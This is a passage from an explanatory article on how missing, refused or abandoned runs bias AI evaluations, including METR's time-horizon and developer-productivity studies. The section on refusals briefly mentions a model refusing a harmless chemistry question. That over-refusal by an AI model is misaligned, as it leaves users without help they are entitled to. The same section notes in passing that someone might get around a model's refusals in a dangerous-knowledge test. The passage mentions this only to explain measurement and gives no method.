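| Lost the connection | 8 | 2 |
| **Pass rate if the evaluator drops unscored runs** | 75% | 69% |
| **Pass rate if the evaluator counts them as failures** | 60% | 68% |

Model A leads by about six points under the first rule and trails by eight under the second. A third rule is to count runs that hit the time limit as failures but repeat those that lost their connection. If six of A's eight repeats pass and one of B's two does, A scores 66% and B scores 69%. This is the fairest comparison if the time limit is meant to be part of the test. If the aim is to measure what the models could do with unlimited time, A's 12 timed-out runs still count as missing data.

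### Repeating runs without favoring the model

Evaluators can often repeat a test run, unlike a crash or a complaint. METR, an evaluation organization, describes its procedure in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It launches six runs per task, restarts runs when its infrastructure breaks, and checks whether the model had enough tokens to finish.

Repeating runs causes bias if the decision to repeat depends on the score. Suppose a model passes 600 of 1,000 runs, and the evaluator looks for server faults only among the 400 failures. If the evaluator finds faults in 100 of them and repeats those runs, and 60 pass, the pass rate rises to 66%, even if the faults had not affected the original results. A safer rule is to repeat every run that has a particular error code, whether it passed or failed.

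Removing whole tasks can have a similar effect. If an evaluator deletes 20 of 200 tasks as "broken" because no model has solved them, the score of a model that solved 90 tasks rises from 45% to 50%. Some of the 20 may just be hard. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026), which reanalyzes METR's run data, lists five possible sources of bias in its estimates, including selection on the number of runs and this kind of task filtering.

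### What a refusal means

In an ordinary capability test, counting a refusal as wrong makes sense if the evaluator wants to know how often users get a correct answer. A model that refuses a harmless chemistry question has not helped the user.

Counting refusals as wrong answers can make a model look safer than it is in a test of dangerous knowledge. Suppose a model refuses 70 of 100 questions about making a pathogen more dangerous and answers 24 of the other 30 correctly. Its score is 24% if refusals count as wrong and 80% if they are dropped. An ordinary user would get correct answers to 24% of the questions. Someone who found a way around the refusals might get many more, though not necessarily 80%, because the refused questions may be harder. The evaluator could measure this by testing a version of the model without the safeguards.

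If a test measures whether a model complies with harmful requests, a refusal is the correct response. Suppose a model refuses 90 of 100 such requests and gives harmful help with 8 of the other 10. Its rate of harmful responses is 8%. Dropping the refusals would raise the rate to 80%, and counting them as failures would raise it to 98%.

### Weighting the runs that survived

If an evaluator can't repeat the missing runs, inverse probability weighting may correct for them. Suppose a model attempts 500 short tasks and 500 long ones, and that connection errors remove 10% of the short runs and 50% of the long ones:

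| | Short tasks | Long tasks | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| True failures | 100 | 300 | 400 |
| Scored runs | 450 | 250 | 700 |
| Failures among scored runs, if errors ignore the outcome | 90 | 150 | 240 |
| Failures among scored runs, if failing runs break more often | 90 | 90 | 180 |

The true failure rate is 40%. If errors are independent of the outcome within each group, the scored runs show 240 failures out of 700, or 34%, because most scored runs are short tasks, which fail less often. To correct this, the evaluator divides each group's failures by the share of its runs that were scored. The 90 short-task failures become 90 / 0.9 = 100 and the 150 long-task failures become 150 / 0.5 = 300, for a total of 400 failures in 1,000 runs.

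In the earlier notation, Y is 1 for a failure, R is 1 if the run has a score, and X is what the evaluator knows about every run, here the task's length. Write π(X) for the chance that a run of that kind survives. The weighted estimate is the average of R × Y / π(X) over all N runs, with missing runs counting as 0. If R and Y are unrelated once X is known, the expected value within a group is

E[RY / π(X) | X] = P(R = 1 | X) × E[Y | X] / π(X) = E[Y | X],

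because P(R = 1 | X) and π(X) are the same number and cancel. Averaging over the groups gives the true failure rate. The condition about R and Y is the definition of missing at random (MAR). Every group also needs some surviving runs, since no weight can restore a group that has none.

The table's last row shows what happens when the data are missing not at random (MNAR). Suppose that failing runs on long tasks last longer and lose their connection more often, so that 30% of them survive, compared with 80% of passing long runs. Half the long runs still survive, so the weights don't change. The unweighted failure rate is 180 / 700, or 26%, and the weighted rate is (100 + 180) / 1,000, or 28%, so weighting removes only about a sixth of the error.

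### The missing-data check in MIRROR

Wang (2026) used weighting to check a result that had many missing runs. The result came from *MIRROR*, a benchmark that tests whether AI models act sensibly when a task requires a skill they are bad at. In one experiment, each task had two parts that needed different skills, and Wang compared two setups. In the first, the model decided for itself whether to attempt each part. In the second, an outside program could send the parts the model was weak at elsewhere, for example to a person.

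The main measure was the confident failure rate, the share of parts in a model's weak areas that the model attempted and got wrong. Declining a part never counts as a failure, so a model that declined everything would score a perfect 0%. The measure therefore doesn't include the effort of finding someone else to do the declined parts.

Errors in the interfaces through which Wang reached the models left 28% of the task parts in this experiment without data. Wang recalculated the result under four treatments:

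| Treatment of missing parts | Failure rate, model decides | Failure rate, outside routing | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 64.5% | 18.9% | 72.9% |
| Inverse probability weighting | 64.6% | 18.9% | 72.9% |
| Count them as wrong | 70.6% | 34.9% | 55.5% |
| Moderate allowance for MNAR | Not given | Not given | 12.3% to 77.8% |

The reductions differ slightly from those implied by the two failure rates, presumably because Wang averaged each model's own reduction.

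Weighting can reveal only bias related to recorded factors, such as the model, the subject and the question's difficulty, so the missing data may have caused bias even though the first two rows agree. In the MNAR example above, the two estimates were also close, at 26% and 28%, but the true value was 40%. If every group had lost the same share of runs, all the weights would have been equal and the two estimates would have been identical, no matter how much the errors had distorted the results within each group.

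Wang's tests suggested that the data were not missing completely at random (MCAR), since some recorded factors predicted which parts were missing. Wang examined response length among other factors, but a failed call has no complete response to measure. If hard questions led to long answers and long answers broke the connection, weighting might not correct the resulting bias.

The reduction would be smallest if the missing parts were all successes when the model decided for itself and all failures under routing. With 28% missing in both conditions, the average rates in the table would then give a reduction of about 10%. This treatment is more pessimistic than counting every missing part as wrong, which Wang calls conservative. The opposite extreme would give about 82%, so Wang's "moderate" range is nearly as wide as the worst-case bounds. The low end seems unlikely, because the routing program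 would have taken many of the missing parts away from the model before it could get them wrong.

The amount of missing data is also unclear. According to the paper's data sheet, interface failures made up about 3–4% of trial records for the models that Wang kept. The 28% may include excluded models, one of which had no successful calls. The rates in the table suggest a figure in between. Counting missing parts as wrong would produce those increases if about 17% were missing when the model decided and 20% under routing, assuming the missing share was similar for every model.

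A direct check would be to repeat a random sample of the failed calls in each condition. If 200 repeated calls had about the same failure rate as the calls that originally succeeded, the MNAR range could be much narrower. This would work for any model still available, but one of the excluded models disappeared from its interface during the study.

Runs with a score can also contain errors caused by software misreading responses. Across MIRROR's experiments, the software couldn't read 5.9% of responses, and the share ranged from 0% to 16%. A human audit of 420 items found 42 disagreements with the automatic labels, 40 of which came from the software misreading a response.

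### Simulations of all three mechanisms

Qu and colleagues tested how missing answers affect statistical models that estimate each AI model's ability and each question's difficulty. They simulated 1,000 AI models answering 1,000 questions, then deleted answers in three ways, repeating each setup 50 times:

- For MCAR, they deleted up to 80% of the answers at random. Their method became less accurate as more went missing, but it remained about as accurate as the better alternatives and ran up to 50 times faster.
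- For MAR, they made answers more likely to be missing for models and questions further down the list. The results were similar.
- For MNAR, they deleted wrong answers, as described earlier. Their method still ranked the models well, but mirt, a widely used statistics package, failed to produce any estimates.

The MAR test was relatively easy because Qu and colleagues assigned abilities and difficulties at random, so models near the bottom of the list were, on average, no weaker than those near the top. Even a simple average of the surviving answers would have been unbiased. In a real evaluation, weak models might time out more often on hard questions, which would make their surviving scores misleading.

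The MNAR test also treated all models alike by removing their wrong answers to the same questions. Every model then appears to have answered those questions correctly, so they do little to distinguish the models, and the ranking can depend on the unaffected questions. The simulation didn't test what happens if one company's safety filter removes its model's likely mistakes while a competitor's model has to answer. That could change the ranking, as in the example of models A and B.

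All the simulated answers also came from the kind of formula the method assumes, so the results don't show how well the method would work with missing data if real models' abilities didn't fit on a single scale.

### When people don't finish the task

Human attempts can also end without a usable result, and dropping them changes how capable AI models appear. METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task it is predicted to complete half the time. A task's length is the time a skilled person needs to complete it, so METR pays people to attempt the tasks. In January 2026, METR released the current version of the method, Time Horizon 1.1, which expanded the set from 170 to 228 tasks (METR, 2026).

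METR's current method of timing tasks leaves out failed human attempts. According to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), about four people typically attempt each task, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If nobody succeeds, or if METR has no reliable times for another reason, it estimates the time. METR (2026) does count failed AI attempts, because it scores every AI attempt as a pass or a fail.

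Leaving out people's failed attempts makes tasks look shorter, because people who need a long time are more likely to give up or run out of time. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), acknowledges this and concludes that the method underestimates AI models. It gives two reasons for using only successes: measuring how the chance of success rises with time would have required many more attempts, and people also failed for reasons that don't apply to AI models. For example, the payment scheme encouraged them to guess quickly or give up early if they could earn more on another task.

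Another bias works in the opposite direction. METR thinks its times are probably longer than an expert would need at work, because the people it hires are unfamiliar with the project.

### How survival analysis uses unfinished attempts

Survival analysis, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a study, can include the unfinished attempts. Someone who stops after three hours without a solution has shown that they need more than three hours. Suppose four people attempt a task:

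| Person | Time worked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 hours | Finished |
| 2 | 3 hours | Gave up |
| 3 | 4 hours | Finished |
| 4 | 8 hours | Reached the time limit |

The geometric mean of the two successful times is √(2 × 4), or 2.8 hours. The Kaplan-Meier method, the simplest form of survival analysis, instead tracks the share of people who would still be working at each point. One of the four finishes after 2 hours, leaving 75%. Person 2 then drops out, so only two people are still working when person 3 finishes at 4 hours, which halves the share to 37.5%. The estimated median time is 4 hours, when the share first falls below half.

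An analyst can also assume a shape for the distribution of times and find the version that makes the results most probable. Write f(t) for the probability density of finishing at time t and S(t) for the chance of needing longer than t. The analyst maximizes

f(2) × S(3) × f(4) × S(8).

METR found that human times roughly follow a log-normal distribution, meaning their logarithms follow a bell curve. Assuming that distribution, the estimated geometric mean is about 5.2 hours, nearly twice the figure from successes alone. Four attempts are too few for a precise estimate, so an analyst would normally combine data from many tasks.

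Both methods assume that people who stop early would have had the same prospects as those who carried on. A fixed eight-hour limit satisfies this assumption, but giving up may not. If person 2 stopped because they were stuck, they probably needed longer than the others, and even 5.2 hours would be too short. Quick guesses matter less, because a wrong answer after ten minutes shows only that the person needed more than ten minutes, which hardly affects the estimate for a task that takes hours.

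### How much the failed attempts matter

METR (2026) agrees that survival analysis would increase its measured task lengths. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, November 2026) found that accounting for failed human attempts raised AI models' time horizons by 28% to 47%. For Claude Opus 4.5, that would raise METR's estimate from 4 hours 49 minutes to between about 6 and 7 hours. METR's 95% confidence interval for that model already ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes.

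The speed of progress is less sensitive. The doubling time for horizons changed by less than 10% in every version of the reanalysis. If every task were 40% longer than METR thought, every horizon would be 40% longer and the doubling time would stay the same. Even if the oldest models' horizons rose by 28% and the newest models' by 47%, the difference would add only a fifth of a doubling over the whole period.

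Errors that grow with task length could matter more. METR says that most of its longer tasks have no human times, so it may have misjudged how much progress sped up in 2025. ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may also have given harder tasks to stronger people, whose times would make those tasks look too short compared with the easy ones. This could change the doubling time. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this with the public data and has asked METR for the records needed.

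## Developers who declined to work without AI

METR pays software developers to do their own work with and without AI, to measure how much time AI saves them. It decides at random which tasks allow AI, so the two sets should be equally hard on average. But random assignment covers only the tasks that developers submit. By late 2025, some developers would not join METR's study, and others did not submit the tasks they least wanted to do without AI.

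### A slowdown, then a possible speedup

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) describes METR's first trial, in which 16 developers completed 246 tasks on large software projects they knew well. Each developer listed real tasks, such as fixing a bug, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI on each task. METR paid the developers $150 an hour.

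To allow for some tasks being harder than others, the researchers fitted

log(time) = α + β × (1 if AI allowed, otherwise 0) + δ × log(forecast time without AI) + error.

The proportional change in time due to AI is then e^β − 1. The estimate was +19%, so developers took longer when they could use AI. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had cut it by 20%.

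METR (2026) began a follow-up in August 2025 with newer AI tools and lower pay ($50 an hour). The follow-up has data on 57 developers, 143 projects and more than 800 tasks.

| | Developers | Change in time when AI was allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trial | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Follow-up, returning developers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Follow-up, new developers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

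Both follow-up intervals include zero, so neither group's result rules out AI having no effect. The +19% estimate also covers all 16 original developers, while the −18% estimate covers only the 10 who came back. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says the new data suggest "material acceleration", but METR's fuller account calls them only very weak evidence of how much the effect has grown.

### Losses before and after the coin flip

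METR noticed that the follow-up was losing data in three ways:

| What developers did | When | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Refused to join | Before random assignment | The result describes only developers willing to do half their work without AI |
| Withheld tasks | Before random assignment | The result describes only tasks that developers were willing to do without AI |
| Left tasks unfinished when they couldn't use AI | After random assignment | The two sets of tasks are no longer comparable |

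Suppose a developer has ten tasks and withholds the three that AI would speed up most. The coin flip divides the other seven, so the comparison is fair for those seven and misleading only as an estimate for all ten. A developer who refuses to take part has the same effect, except that their whole workload is missing.

In METR's survey, 30% to 50% of developers said they had withheld some tasks from the trial. One developer left out tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 hours without it. Because a task's chance of entering the trial depended on how much time AI would save, the data are missing not at random (MNAR).

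Developers decided which tasks to withhold based on how much time they expected AI to save. The first trial showed that such expectations can be wrong, but its developers were better at judging which tasks AI would help with most. Becker and colleagues found no slowdown on the tasks with the largest forecast savings and greater slowdowns on tasks with smaller forecast savings. The withheld tasks therefore probably had above-average savings, which would make the follow-up's estimates too low for developers' work as a whole.

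Unfinished tasks are a more serious problem because they can bias the result even for the tasks that developers submitted. Suppose that AI halves the time for every task, and that the AI and no-AI groups each contain 50 tasks that would take 1 hour without AI and 50 that would take 5 hours. The average is then 3 hours without AI and 1.5 hours with it. If developers abandon 20 of the long tasks when they can't use AI, the average for the remaining no-AI tasks falls to 2.5 hours, and the apparent saving falls from 50% to 40%.

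Adjusting for forecasts, as in the first trial, could correct this if developers knew in advance which tasks would be long, because the unfinished tasks would then be missing at random (MAR). The adjustment would fail if developers abandoned tasks that turned out harder than forecast.

In the first trial, developers failed to finish 7 tasks without AI and 6 with it, and those who finished everything were still 21% slower with AI. Developers also deliberately dropped 24 other tasks, 11 because they were too hard, but said this had nothing to do with whether they could use AI. In the follow-up, some developers were less likely to finish tasks without AI, and one finished none. METR judged this less serious than the refusals and withheld tasks, but gave no count.

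The recorded times in the follow-up are also less reliable because developers often worked on something else while an AI agent ran. Counting the agent's running time as work would make AI look slower, while leaving out time spent supervising it would make AI look faster.

### Was it the AI or the pay?

METR thinks developers became more selective mainly because they expected more from AI, but acknowledges the pay cut probably contributed. METR changed the pay and the AI tools at the same time, so the trial can't separate their effects.

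The pay cut made working without AI less worthwhile. For the task that takes 2 hours with AI and 20 without, a developer would earn $2,700 for the 18 extra hours at the old rate but $900 at the new one. But at least one developer in the first trial, which paid $150 an hour, had already said they would probably not take part again because they didn't want to do half their work without AI.

The bias in the estimate depends on why developers declined. If they stayed away only because of the pay, and AI would have helped them about as much as it helped those who joined, their absence would make the estimate less precise but not biased. If they stayed away because AI saves them a lot of time, the estimate is too low for developers in general.

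METR could test this by randomly offering developers either $50 or $150 an hour. The offer would affect who joins but should have little effect on how long a given task takes, so it could be the kind of factor that Heckman's selection model needs. If the measured time saving from AI were larger in the better-paid group, that would suggest that low pay was keeping out the developers whom AI helps most.

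### How much withheld tasks could change the result

An analyst can't estimate the saving on withheld tasks from the trial, but can calculate what different assumptions would imply. Let w be the withheld tasks' share of the hours that all the work would take without AI. Then

overall saving = (1 − w) × saving on submitted tasks + w × saving on withheld tasks.

Suppose that new developers withheld 30% of their tasks, that these were as long as the others, and that AI would have cut their time by 60%. The observed saving of 4% then becomes 0.7 × 4% + 0.3 × 60%, or about 21%. Other assumptions give very different results:

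| Withheld share of hours | AI saves nothing on withheld tasks | AI saves 30% | AI saves 60% | AI saves 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4% | 7% | 10% | 13% |
| 30% | 3% | 12% | 21% | 30% |
| 50% | 2% | 17% | 32% | 47% |

The 90% column matches the developer's example of a task taking 2 hours instead of 20. The overall figure also depends on how long the withheld tasks are. If they would take twice as long as the others without AI, these 30% of tasks would account for 46% of the hours, and a 60% saving on them would raise the overall figure to 30%.

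METR's survey doesn't measure w, the share of work withheld, because it counted the developers who withheld tasks rather than the tasks. If 40% of developers each withheld half their work, w would be only 20%. METR could estimate w more accurately by asking developers to list the tasks they withheld, along with their forecasts.

Even without that information, the saving has an upper limit. If w is 30% and AI did the withheld tasks instantly, the overall saving would be 33%. For AI to halve the total time, the withheld tasks would have to make up at least 48% of the hours. The saving has no lower limit, because AI could in principle make a task take any amount longer.

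These figures leave out sampling error. With w at 30% and a 60% saving on withheld tasks, the confidence interval for new developers' savings becomes about 12% to 29%. The figures also leave out the developers who refused to join, and METR hasn't said how many there were.

### An independent reanalysis

In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, the blogger TFD (2026) used METR's public data to estimate how AI might have affected task times for the missing developers and tasks. Across the whole sample, AI reduced task times by 6%. The saving was 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten by at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. A model that let the effect vary between developers gave an average saving of 7% and a maximum of 25% for any one developer.

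TFD then assumed that half the tasks and half the developers were missing. It also assumed that savings on the missing tasks would be 7 percentage points higher (the gap between 12% and 5%) and that every missing developer would benefit as much as the developer with the 25% saving. Averaging the four combinations of observed and missing tasks and developers (roughly 7%, 14%, 25% and 32%) gives an overall saving of about 20%.

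This is close to the 21% in the example above, but only by coincidence, since the two calculations use different assumptions. TFD deliberately uses values that favor a large speedup, including the one-hour threshold, and says the method can't truly correct for selection. Assuming that every missing developer matches the best one in the sample probably overstates the speedup. But the assumption about tasks may understate it, because developers may have withheld tasks on which AI would have saved far more than 12%.

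### Which tasks belong in the average

Recovering every withheld task would not fully show how much AI helps, because people choose different work once they have AI. METR's *Task Substitution and Uplift* (2026) gives the example of an engineer who writes four documents and four pieces of code in an eight-hour day. AI doubles the engineer's coding speed but doesn't change their writing speed, so they produce four documents and eight pieces of code.

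AI cuts the time needed for the old mix of work from 8 hours to 6, a saving of 25%, and for the new mix from 12 hours to 8, a saving of 33%. The engineer is therefore 33% faster on the old mix (8 / 6 = 1.33) and 50% faster on the new one (12 / 8 = 1.5). Under METR's simplifying assumptions, the value of the engineer's work rises by 33% to 50%.

Some withheld tasks may be ones that developers would never have attempted without AI. METR calls a task a "Cadillac task" if it adds little value and someone does it only because AI has made it quick. AI may save 90% of the time on such a task, but counting it at full weight would overstate how much more useful work the developer gets done.

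### What each redesign would repair

METR has proposed several changes to the trial, none of which would repair all three losses completely:

| Change | Refusals to join | Withheld tasks | Unfinished tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give everyone fixed tasks | Little help | Repairs | Little help |
| Run shorter, more intensive studies | Helps | Helps | Helps |
| Pay more | Helps | Helps | Helps if pay depends on finishing |
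| Assign whole developers to AI or no AI | Makes worse | Helps | Little help |

With fixed tasks, developers can't withhold the ones that AI would speed up most. Some may still refuse to take part or give up, but the researchers would know which tasks were missing. But fixed tasks may not resemble real work. In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), every programmer had to build the same simple web server. According to Becker and colleagues, AI gave a 56% speedup in that trial, but the task was unlike most software development and probably similar to examples in the AI's training data.

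Fixed tasks would also be fairly cheap to repeat. The LessWrong post *We need to get serious about uplift studies* estimates that testing people with each new AI model on 50 one-hour tasks would cost about $10,000. Having two or three engineers attempt each task would multiply that cost. Each new model would require different engineers, because anyone who had seen a task before would do it faster. Measuring how long the tasks take without AI would cost extra, and METR's existing no-AI times, from its time-horizon research, leave out failed attempts.

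In a shorter study, developers give up AI for less time, so more of them may agree to take part and follow the rules. But a shorter study might have to exclude tasks that take days, and AI may save the most time on those tasks.

Higher pay could attract reluctant developers, but an hourly rate doesn't reward them for finishing tasks. METR decided against paying bonuses for completed tasks in the first trial because developers might have split up their work or lowered its quality.

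Assigning each developer to AI or no AI for the whole study would remove some of the reasons to withhold particular tasks. But the developers most attached to AI would be even less willing to join, and anyone who quit after being assigned to the no-AI group would make the two groups less comparable. The result would also be less precise. If a tenth of the variation in adjusted times came from differences between developers, 800 tasks, at about 14 per developer, would provide about as much information as 350 independent ones.

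### What METR has published instead

METR doesn't appear to have published a redesigned trial. Its *Notes* include none up to November 16, 2026, and *研究*, a Chinese version of its research list, shows none up to late July. METR has instead published evidence collected without requiring anyone to give up AI.

METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) examined 5,305 records of seven staff members using Claude Code. A language model estimated how long each task would have taken without AI, and its estimates suggested that the staff worked 1.5 to 13 times as fast with it. This method is biased in the opposite direction from the trial, because it leaves out tasks that people didn't think were worth using AI for. METR calls the result a soft upper bound.

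In METR's (2026) survey of 349 technical workers, the median respondent thought AI made them three times as fast. Median estimates of how much AI increased the value of their work were lower, at 1.4 to 2 times. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, so the sample may overrepresent AI enthusiasts. METR's own staff, who responded at a much higher rate, reported the smallest gains. METR suspects this is because its staff knew that developers in the first trial had overestimated how much AI helped.

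Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated that AI coding agents had more than doubled the output of individual researchers at the company. The calculation assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and others at METR disagree with the conclusion.

In November, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks. The estimate measures progress in AI, not time saved per task, so it can't replace the trial. Outsiders also can't fully check it, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of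 AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).
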